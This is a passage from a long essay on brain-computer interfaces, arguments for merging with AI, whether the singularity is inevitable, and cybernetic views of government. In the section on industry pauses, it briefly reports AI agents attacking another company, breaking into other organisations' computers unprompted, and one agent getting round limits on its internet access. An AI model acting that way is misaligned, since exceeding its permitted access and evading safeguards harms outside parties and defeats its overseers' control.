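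All these trials treat people with paralysis or severe speech loss, for whom surgery may be well worth the risk. Infobae cites a 2023 safety report on 14 BrainGate participants that counted 68 adverse events related to the device, mostly skin irritation, and six serious events linked to the device or the surgery. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe, because the studies are small and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Threads also displace brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible alternative, in which neurons grown outside the body would be placed on the cortex and grow into it, but the patent doesn't show that this works. Healthy people would take similar risks for a much smaller gain, unless a direct link let them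 do something they couldn't do with their hands or voice.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Elon Musk has said that the long-term purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is to make people "symbiotic with AI", because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow. He assumes that people must exchange information with AI much faster to keep up with it, that their bodies slow them down, and that an implant would bypass the body.

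Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 possible actions. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

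(120 ÷ 60) words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

At that rate a 16-hour waking day comes to 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes, which is about the information in a longish novel.

The next table compares other activities with typing. The figures for speech and finger typing through an implant use the same conversion from words to bits as the calculation above.

| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
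|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking at the pace of a lecture | 13 | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 | Zheng and Meister |
| Imagined handwriting through an implant | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Attempted speech through an implant, 62 words a minute | About 5 | Zheng and Meister |
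| Imagined finger typing through an implant, 40 words a minute | About 3 | Tesla Mag |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving is the best evidence that the limit lies inside the brain. Competitors study the cube, then put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. They spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, but if their hands were the bottleneck, turning it would take most of the time. The eyes are not the bottleneck either, since the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second. The brain discards almost all of this before it affects what a person does, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody has explained why. If they are right about where the limit is, a faster connection to a computer would not speed up communication. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through an implant than by telephone.

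Neuralink's best result so far fits this prediction. In October the company announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second, which it said exceeded the performance of most able-bodied people. ETV Bharat notes that nobody has checked the comparison independently. The score also depends on the test. Neuralink puts an ordinary mouse user at 8 to 10 bits a second, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* gives averages between 4.8 and 6.4. Reaching this range is a huge gain for a paralysed person, but a healthy person can already do roughly as well with a mouse.

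The estimate of 10 bits may be too low. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and put speech at about 39 bits a second. They measured how well a listener could predict each syllable from the one before, whereas the typing estimate lets the reader use all of the preceding text. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that there is a bottleneck but places it below 50 bits a second. Angle runs Paradromics, which markets itself on high data rates. Even 50 bits a second is only 360 kilobytes a day, so the higher estimate doesn't make Musk's argument work.

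In *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, Paradromics gives a better reason to want more electrodes. To work out accurately what someone is trying to say, a device may need to capture far more than 10 bits of neural data a second, just as a microphone records far more data than the words contain. That justifies building better implants for patients, but it does not mean that people have more to say than they can express.

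Zheng and Meister measure behaviour, so their figures would not include any faster stream of thought that never reached it. Jiang treats the size of such a stream as an open question but doubts that a device could simply release it. A decoder that reads deeply enough will pick up words a person is considering, suppressing or silently reading, and only she can decide which of them count as her speech. Having her approve each word limits the output to the speed of her approval, but without that step the machine may publish thoughts she never chose to express, which raises the question of rights over brain data.

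Musk's worry reflects a real problem. A person can direct a capable machine with very few bits, much as a minister can start a large programme with one sentence, but checking the machine's work takes far longer. AI systems already write faster than anyone reads. Sending their output straight into the brain would not let anyone check it sooner, because people also take in information at about 10 bits a second. Shorter reports, independent audits and slower machines would all do more than a brain link to keep people in control.

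### Altman's choice between merging and disappearing

Altman bases his case for merging on conflict between species, not on bandwidth. In *The Merge* he wrote that superhuman AI is going to happen unless people destroy themselves first, and he predicted conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant. He concluded that people will either work out how to merge or serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that a bootloader is a program that prepares a computer for its main software and then has nothing left to do.

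Musk used the same image in 2014, when he said he hoped humanity was not just a bootloader. He sounded happier about the idea on 5 October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes the post and reports that many readers took it as approval of replacing humanity.

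Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing critic of transhumanism, objects that the vast majority of people want neither to hand power to a superintelligence nor to live as uploaded minds. Torres says approximately everyone on Earth is opposed but offers no survey, so the claim is overstated. Still, the objection points to an option that Altman left out, which is not to build the superintelligence. People might also build AI systems that remain tools, which Altman seemed to favour in May when he wrote that OpenAI wanted to augment people, not replace them. Or they might live unaltered under machines that look after them, which is how Torres describes the future that some AI forecasters now propose. Each of these options may be undesirable or hard to achieve, but anyone who argues that people must either merge with machines or disappear has to rule them out.

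Some advocates argue against banning smarter-than-human AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Torres quotes, thinks a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". His objection still allows for a pause or slower development. Altman's own reason was that progress "probably cannot be stopped", which would make the choice unavoidable if true. But he ended the essay by calling for worldwide coordination, and people who can coordinate on how to merge might also be able to agree not to build some technologies.

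Altman's premise about conflict is also weak. He assumes that machines will try to dominate, but whether they do depends on how people build them. If some do, merging with other machines will not remove them. For the merge to bring peace, somebody would have to stop everyone from building powerful AI systems outside it, which is about as hard as stopping superintelligence altogether.

The Nation argues that a successful merge would also end humanity, because uploaded minds would be different enough from biological humans to count as a new species. If so, both of Altman's options lead to replacement. This is plausible for uploading but not for a cochlear implant or a brain-controlled cursor, and Altman's essay includes forms of merging that range from electrodes to friendship with a chatbot.

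Hyperdimensional makes a more modest argument for merging, that it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. On this view, merging would protect self-government because enhanced citizens could still follow what their machines were doing. This is the most attractive reason to merge, but it requires a device that improves understanding. The implants of 2026 restore movement and speech, and the 10-bit limit is a reason to doubt that faster ones would do more.

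### Would the merged person still be you?

Even if the most ambitious proposals worked, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019), the being who came out of the procedure might not be the person who went in. She argues against Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern of information, like the shape a stream keeps while water flows through it. If a machine scanned your brain without harming it and started a copy, the copy would have your pattern, but you would still be there. The two of you would then live different lives, so you could not both be the same person. Having your pattern is therefore not enough to make the copy you, and destroying your brain during the scan would not change that.

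Radical enhancement also creates a difficulty for people who share Kurzweil's view that a person is a pattern. If they are right, a large enough change to the pattern ends the person, even if the body survives. Advocates would need to say how much can change before that happens, and Schneider thinks they have no good answer.

Gradual replacement is the best reply. In the paper that restated Good's argument, Chalmers imagined surgeons replacing 1% of a brain each month for 100 months. There seems to be no month in which one person dies and another takes her place, so the person at the end should be the one who began. He found this more reassuring than a sudden copy. But small changes can add up to a large one, and Schneider says that artificial parts might not support consciousness. Moravec's button could not settle this, because an accurate simulation would make the patient report no difference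 even if she no longer felt anything.

Nobody knows who is right. If Schneider is, a person who uploads her mind to avoid being left behind will die, and her successor will remember wanting to survive. No test would have warned the person who died, and she could not have undone the decision.

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that merging with machines is far less strange than it sounds. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), he argues that human minds have always incorporated tools. He and David Chalmers laid the groundwork for this argument in "The Extended Mind" (1998), using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind because it does the job of memory, provided that Otto always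 has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what it contains, and wrote those things down because he had accepted them. If they are right, people who think with pens and phones have already merged with their tools.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that using AI or having an implant must make a person less human, but it does not answer Schneider's objection to uploading. Otto's notebook adds to a working brain, whereas Moravec's surgeon removes the brain. The notebook can be part of Otto's mind even if it could not carry on as Otto after his death.

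Clark and Chalmers's conditions are also hard to meet in everyday use of machines. Otto wrote his own notebook, and nobody else can rewrite it. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has not accepted its claims as Otto accepted the address, and may not have read them. A company can also change its AI system overnight without telling its users. If the system has become part of how someone thinks, the company has then altered part of her mind.

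## Does calling the singularity inevitable take the decision away from the public?

Altman recommended merging partly because he thought progress towards superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped". Advocates of the singularity have said similar things for decades, and several critics reply that saying so helps make it true.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "inevitable". Someone who calls superintelligence inevitable may mean that it will come, that no company or country can prevent it by holding back alone, or that even a joint decision by every government would fail to prevent it. Only the third claim would leave the public with nothing to decide. A forecast that superintelligence will come doesn't rule out people choosing it, just as a forecast that a couple will marry doesn't mean they have no say.

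### Vinge and Kurzweil on stopping

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge argued from competition that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He accepted that it might be impossible. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and Vinge expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s without a singularity. But if a singularity was possible, he thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Advances in automation, he argued, bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

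This is a good reason to think that nobody acting alone can stop superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to think that all governments together could not. If they all enforced a ban, "someone else" would have to be a group that had escaped every one of them. Such a group was easy to imagine in 1993, but training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Such a project may become easier to hide. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, and after five more years at that rate a secret project could do the same work with about 1/243 of the computing power.

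Vinge applied the argument to safety too. He thought any rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators". He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought people were free to set the conditions in which it starts. This left people a choice about how the singularity begins but not about whether it does, and he admitted that it might be hard to tell which nudge would help.

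Kurzweil made his case in reply to Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could endanger humanity, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous research. Max More, the Extropian, dismissed this as unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the developments were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that only "a worldwide totalitarian system" could halt such progress. According to Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*,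 he also thought that heavy regulation would make governments more secretive and drive private work underground.

"Economic suicide" describes a country that gives up progress while its rivals carry on, so it is another reason not to act alone. The warning about tyranny concerns collective action, but it is mainly about the harm that would come with it, since Kurzweil grants that a terrible kind of world government might conceivably stop the technology.

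How coercive a ban would have to be depends on how much it forbids. Kurzweil was thinking of bans on whole fields such as nanotechnology, which he saw as the result of countless separate projects to make things smaller. A limit on the largest AI training runs would be far narrower. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and have not needed totalitarian rule to do it.

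Kurzweil himself has supported narrow restraint. In October 2005 he and Joy argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* mentions their article and criticises his preference for leaving AI to an "open free-market system", an approach he would probably not recommend for nuclear weapons.

### Winner on autonomous technology

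The political theorist Langdon Winner, who spent decades studying the fear that technology has slipped out of human control, suggested in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) asking "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?". In a passage quoted in *Reframing Technocracy*, he wondered whether an advanced technological society runs on necessities that apply no matter who holds power. Competition between states could be one of them, so this question is more compatible with Vinge's view than Winner's later writing is.

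Winner also thought people feel powerless because they want to use things without understanding how they work or where they come from. Technology gives them what he called, in an extract in *Technology Is A License To Forget*, a "license to forget". If he is right, people have lost control partly because they stopped paying attention, and they could recover some of it by paying attention again.

Winner's 1998 MIT Technology Review column, *Prophets of Inevitability*, argues that "nothing is historically necessary" in technological change. He wrote that historians and sociologists of technology find choices and conflicts behind changes that people who predict an inevitable future attribute to laws. His example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades earlier.

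I don't think the refrigerator does much damage to Vinge.

Gas and electric refrigerators both keep food cold, so their history shows a choice between two designs. It doesn't show that anyone could have prevented refrigeration, and Vinge's claim is about whether a capability arrives at all. An industry largely made that choice of design, so people can have control over a technology while the public has little say in it.

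Winner's better argument is that belief in an inescapable trend can be self-fulfilling. If everyone holds that belief, the people who ought to decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology won't bother to fight the trend, which will probably make it inescapable. They may have more power than they think. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, on the history of information technology, argues that users often resist the futures that others prescribe for them, which helps to explain why so many of those futures never arrived. Users can resist a brain implant in this way, but not a superintelligence inside a laboratory.

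Winner discussed the advocates of a posthuman future in *Are Humans Obsolete?* (2002) and *Resistance Is Futile* (2004), whose title is the catchphrase of the Borg, the Star Trek cyborgs who absorb everyone they meet. The earlier essay opens with a promise that defenders of science have made since Bacon and Descartes, that science would benefit humanity as a whole. Descartes thought it would be a sin against "the general good of mankind" to keep his physics to himself. Anyone who expects humans to become obsolete will find it hard to make the same promise, because the people who pay for the research may not be the ones who gain from it. Transhumanists can reply that, like Huxley, they want to enhance the people alive today. But then they are offering the public something it can ask for evidence about and turn down.

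### How an "if" becomes a "then"

A writer can also make a technology seem inevitable without claiming that it is. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described sentences that begin with "if" some technology becomes possible and end with what people must "then" do about it now, so that a remote possibility is treated as a fact. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, gave the example of ageing. If people could ever conquer it, they would reasonably have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. The trick is to conclude from this that anyone who doubts today's research into immortality is already complicit in murder.

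Vinge's paper first treats the singularity as conditional, with the phrase "if the technological Singularity can happen". Later he drops the condition and says he has argued that its coming is "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible, although nothing in between establishes that a singularity is possible.

Nordmann thought exponential graphs encourage the same mistake. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, brain-computer interfaces had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that Moore's law is not a law of history, and that it held for chips partly because the industry used it as a roadmap. The forecast was too optimistic but not absurd, given how well implants now decode attempted speech.

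Nordmann preferred the way people had dealt with global warming. They checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. Likewise, he wanted people to ask why they should accept a promise about the future, instead of asking what the future will bring. His criticism also applies to opponents of enhancement. He called debates about enhancement "future friendly" even when the participants are outraged by the future they discuss, because arguing about that future makes it more believable.

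Nordmann's advice to save ethical concern for present technologies now looks mistaken on AI. He criticised Bostrom for arguing that people should consider human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could safely assume that it wouldn't happen. Bostrom's conclusion now looks sensible, because even a small chance of a very large harm deserves some thought in advance, and a public that waits for certainty may find that companies have already decided. Urueña (2022) objects that Nordmann overlooked how varied the practices of anticipation are, and people can use a scenario to compare their options without predicting anything. But Nordmann was right that claims about the future should keep their "if", as Chalmers's did with the condition "absent defeaters".

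### O'Sullivan on prediction as politics

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the singularity is presented as a matter of when, not if, because powerful people benefit from that framing. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, he calls the warnings of Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions", and writes that when executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". He argues that forecasts of superintelligence draw money and researchers away from other approaches to AI, leaving fewer alternatives to the future they predict. Placing that future five to twenty years away justifies investing now while postponing accountability. Each company also points to a less careful rival, or to China, so that slowing down looks irresponsible.

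Money plausibly helps these forecasts come true, but a prediction isn't false because someone profits from it. O'Sullivan also says that the promised date keeps getting pushed back. Many forecasters have done this, but Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for two decades.

More seriously, O'Sullivan conflates the belief that superintelligence is possible with the belief that nobody can stop it. He names Yudkowsky as a source of the superintelligence story, yet Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, took the possibility of superintelligence seriously and therefore wanted a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that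 it would be safe and controllable.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaigning group, so its questions may be slanted, but their wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### When does racing make sense?

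A small game helps show when talk of inevitability can do harm. Two companies each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if winning is safe | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if winning is dangerous | 2 | 2 |

Suppose winning is safe. If its rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a simplified version of Vinge's argument.

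Now suppose the technology is so dangerous that racing alone yields only 2. If the rival holds back, a company does better to hold back too, which yields 3. If the rival races, racing is still better, by 2 to 1. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p, holding back yields 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, on average, while racing yields 2. Holding back is better whenever p is above one half.

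Even a small chance of disaster can have this effect. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and −16 if it ends in disaster. With a 5% chance of disaster, the average value is exactly 3, and at any higher risk joint restraint becomes stable.

Talk of inevitability can decide the outcome if winning is dangerous, but it makes no difference if winning is safe, because the companies will then race whatever they expect their rivals to do. When winning is dangerous, an executive who convinces everyone that the rivals are bound to race lowers p, and once p falls below one half, racing is the sensible response. Winner's self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore most worrying if the technology is dangerous, as many AI executives say it is.

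Agreements can make restraint stable even when winning is safe, provided that cheats get caught. Racing secretly gains a company 1 point, so a penalty of 2 will deter it only if the chance of detection is above one half. Trust is harder with more companies, because each one adds another chance that someone races. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten rivals it is 35%. Rivals who compete repeatedly can also punish each other in later rounds, but the winner of a race to superintelligence might never have to compete again.

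The public has no move in this game. If a company wins, its executives may become enormously rich, but most of the people a disaster would harm own no shares in the company. Racing can therefore be worth 4 to the company and much less to everyone else. A government could change the company's payoffs, for instance by making it liable for the harm.

### What people have managed to stop

Joy's best example of restraint was the United States' decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. He explained that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would have added to the threats to Americans. In the terms of the game, racing alone had a poor payoff, but the Soviet Union evidently disagreed. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built an enormous programme.

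Verification worked better for nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. Biologists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the following year. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies, his experiment did not set off a race; scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

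So restraint can survive competition, and even a single violation. But none of these technologies offered profits close to those companies expect from AI, and a genetics laboratory that waited a few months did not risk losing its whole business.

### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company would set this condition if it expected that its competitors would keep developing AI while it paused.

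AI companies did stop some work later that year, after their own systems had frightened them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company in July, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again because an agent had got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI must have given something up by making these decisions while its rivals were still competing. But it chose when to stop, and it said it would resume when it was confident in its own safeguards.

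Others wanted a slower pace for the whole industry. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone, and METR's November study found that Anthropic was accelerating. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

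President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026), although he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies that month. His refusal makes an agreement to slow down much less likely, but it is evidence against inevitability because an elected president was declining to use a power he thought he had.

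The executives' appeals contradict part of O'Sullivan's account. He wrote that the logic of the race "forecloses any possibility of genuine pause", but within a year the heads of rival companies were asking for a slower pace. Altman, who had thought that progress probably could not be stopped, now wanted to pace it. Executives who ask for coordination have given up the claim that no collective decision could work, and now say only that acting alone would be too risky for them.

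O'Sullivan has a stronger case on the question of who decides. The companies chose when to pause and for how long, and their leaders proposed the terms on which the industry might slow down. He could add that the appeals cast executives as the "reluctant guardians" he had described. But if racing and asking to slow down both count as evidence for his view, it is hard to see what would count against it. A fairer test is whether the companies will accept a limit on their speed that costs them money and that they cannot lift themselves, and none of the pauses and pledges of 2026 met that test.

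## Do these accounts treat society as a computing system?

Executives who call for a coordinated slowdown are treating the pace of AI as something people can decide together. Some critics think that writers on the singularity leave little room for such decisions, because they picture society as a computer and politics as a calculation that people do slowly and badly. The critics often run three claims together:

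- Societies process information.
- The best way to study a society is as an information processor.
- Politics is a computation that a better processor could take over.

Societies do process information. Tax offices turn records into bills, and elections turn millions of votes into a parliament. Studying societies mainly as information processors is a choice of method, and it works better for some questions than for others. It may explain why a government heard about a famine too late, but it probably doesn't explain why citizens would die for their country.

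Believing that a processor could take over politics also requires assuming that people have agreed on the problem and that it doesn't matter who solves it. Suppose a program could predict every citizen's vote perfectly. It could name the winner without an election, but nobody would have voted. Anyone who thinks something would be missing rejects the idea that a processor could take over politics, but can still accept that elections process information.

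### What the advocates wrote

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil tells the history of the universe as a history of information, divided into six epochs according to what holds the information. Atoms and molecules hold it in the first epoch, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and technology in the fourth. In the fifth, which begins with the singularity, human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth until it saturates the matter and energy of the universe, which then "wakes up".

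Kurzweil's epochs go straight from brains to tools, with none for language, law or the state. When he discusses politics, he treats it as an effect of information technology. For example, he credits fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers with breaking the Soviet state's control of information, and thinks they did more to defeat the 1991 coup than Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank. He is strongly committed to studying societies as information processors, but he doesn't propose that a computer should govern. His view that a person is a pattern of information doesn't imply this either, because people could be patterns of information and still think, argue and vote.

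Matteo Pasquinelli objects in e-flux that Kurzweil finds computation where there is none, such as in the water molecules of the ocean. He argues that computing means extracting valuable information and discarding the rest, and that only people do this. Many physicists would disagree, because they use "information" in a sense that involves no purpose. His point works better as a warning about government, since the people who design a census also decide what information the state will not have.

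Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge came closer to the takeover claim in *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report they edited for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It discussed combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. CNET quotes their hope that the century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity" and greater compassion, with humanity perhaps becoming "like a single, transcendent nervous system". According to CNET, they suggested that a networked society could help to overcome today's social and political crises. Nerve cells do not disagree about where the body should go, so the comparison leaves out the main reason people need politics. Roco and Bainbridge offered the comparison tentatively and admitted that it was hard to find the right metaphor for something a century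 away.

In one chapter of the report, Gerold Yonas of Sandia National Laboratories and Jessica Glicken Turnley of Galisteo Consulting Group proposed a predictive science of how societies behave, combining data from the life and social sciences. They hoped it would let people stop harmful behaviour before it did damage and encourage behaviour that served the social good. Even with better predictions, somebody would still have to decide what counts as harmful.

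Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, has tested ideas of this kind. In *Social Physics* (2014) he looks for mathematical relationships between the flow of ideas among people and what those people do. In one experiment, his team tried to get members of young families near the university to be more active, paying some participants when their own activity rose and others when a friend's did. By Pentland's account, paying people for a friend's activity produced nearly four times as much improvement per dollar as paying them for their own.

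The friends' influence got people to walk more, which few would object to, but it worked whether or not the friends gave anyone a reason to exercise. Pentland hoped that similar methods would help to design better cities and governments. He also proposed a "New Deal on Data", under which people could possess the data about themselves, control how others use it, and have it destroyed. These rights belong to individuals, and he says much less about how citizens would decide together what the system should steer them towards.

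The best-known name for this outlook is "dataism". The columnist David Brooks used the word in *The New York Times* in 2013, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari later made it popular. In *Homo Deus* (2016), Harari describes dataists as believing that the universe consists of flows of data and that the value of anything is its contribution to processing them. On this view, capitalism defeated communism because it spread the processing among many people instead of sending everything to Moscow. Harari himself is a critic of dataism. He fears that humans will lose their value once machines process data better, and he ends by calling for a critical examination of the dogma. He still shares some of its method, and in *Nexus* (2024) he again compares democracies and dictatorships as information networks.

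### Dubarle's machine for governing

All these writers owe something to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who coined the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for "steersman". The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, gives the example of a lift whose outer door opens only when the lift has arrived. He put communication and control in the same science because anyone who gives an order needs a message back showing that it was understood and obeyed. He wrote that society "can only be understood through a study of the messages" within it and the means of sending them.

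Wiener also anticipated Kurzweil's view of persons. "We are not stuff that abides," he wrote, "but patterns that perpetuate themselves." He thought only technical difficulties prevented people from sending a human being by telegraph. He therefore accepted two of the three claims, and stated them more strongly than many of today's transhumanists do.

The takeover claim came from Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with an interest in logic, who reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book appeared. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, which would collect information about production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation would probably develop. Dubarle thought of public affairs as a game with a great many players. The machine would make the state the best-informed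 player in every part of the game, and the state could then win without violence because anyone else would face a choice between immediate ruin and "planned co-operation".

Dubarle thought this machine would face a problem because the rules of human affairs change over time, partly through people's reactions to what has just happened. His example was that year's US presidential election, in which the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most of the players were either ignorant enough for one skilled player to exploit them or willing to hand their decisions to a few people with arbitrary privileges. He warned of a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" might require deliberate injustice, and called it "worse than hell for every clear mind".

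Wiener quoted the review at length and agreed that it was alarming, but he thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He considered the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. Leaders might not need the machines if they adopted political techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where officials were applying game theory to military policy and propaganda.

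Wiener also had reasons to doubt that the machine would work. In *Cybernetics* he had warned that conditions change too much for social statistics to cover the long periods his mathematics required. Figures for the steel industry before and after the Bessemer process, for example, in effect describe two different industries. A machine can also only help people who know what they want. Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and very little "know-what", and told of an engineer who bought a player piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music.

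Wiener's answer is still the best correction to stories in which computers seize power, but he was writing about machines that were "helpless by themselves", and some AI agents of 2026 have broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Wiener foresaw part of this problem when he wrote that a machine able to learn would be "in no way obliged" to make the decisions people would have made or would accept.

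Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, reports that Dubarle had become less alarmed by September 1950, when he thought the means for a scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Triclot also argues that Dubarle's fantasy reflected how French engineers understood computers. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, which failed in 1952, modelled his machine on an office full of human calculators. If Triclot is right, people imagined government as a computer partly because engineers had already modelled computers on offices.

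Later writers have returned to this idea. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, notes that Dubarle's article closely resembles a 2014 warning by the philosopher Cynthia Fleury, who attacked the dogma that probability is the only relevant source of decisions. Moatti considers Dubarle the less alarmed of the two, which is hard to reconcile with Dubarle's phrase "worse than hell". Helbing (2025), in *Emerging Cybernetic Societies in the Age of Nano-, Neuro-and Quantum Technologies*, reviews the prospects for "data-driven, cybernetic governance" and calls for public debate about its ethics.

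### When people adapt to the model

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the first well-known attack on this outlook from inside the computer industry. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) listed six beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". They include the ideas that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, and that computers will soon transform life and matter. He named Kurzweil and Moravec among the believers. Lanier admired Wiener and accepted cybernetics as "a great metaphor", but he objected to people who treated it as the only one.

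His best example is the credit score. He wrote that Americans borrow money they don't need so that simple computer programs will rate them well: "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart." A model of society can therefore become more accurate because people have changed their behaviour to suit it. Someone who looks only at its accuracy will take the improvement as proof that the model was right.

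Other parts of the essay have aged badly. Lanier called artificial intelligence "an intellectual mistake" and said there was no evidence that humans could write software that could start designing its own successors. AI systems now do a good deal of the work of AI research. His argument about credit scores still holds, because people have at least as much reason to adapt to a program that judges them well as to one that judges them badly. His list of beliefs also doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, its main target. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier's objection to people who dismiss subjective experience as unreal or unimportant.

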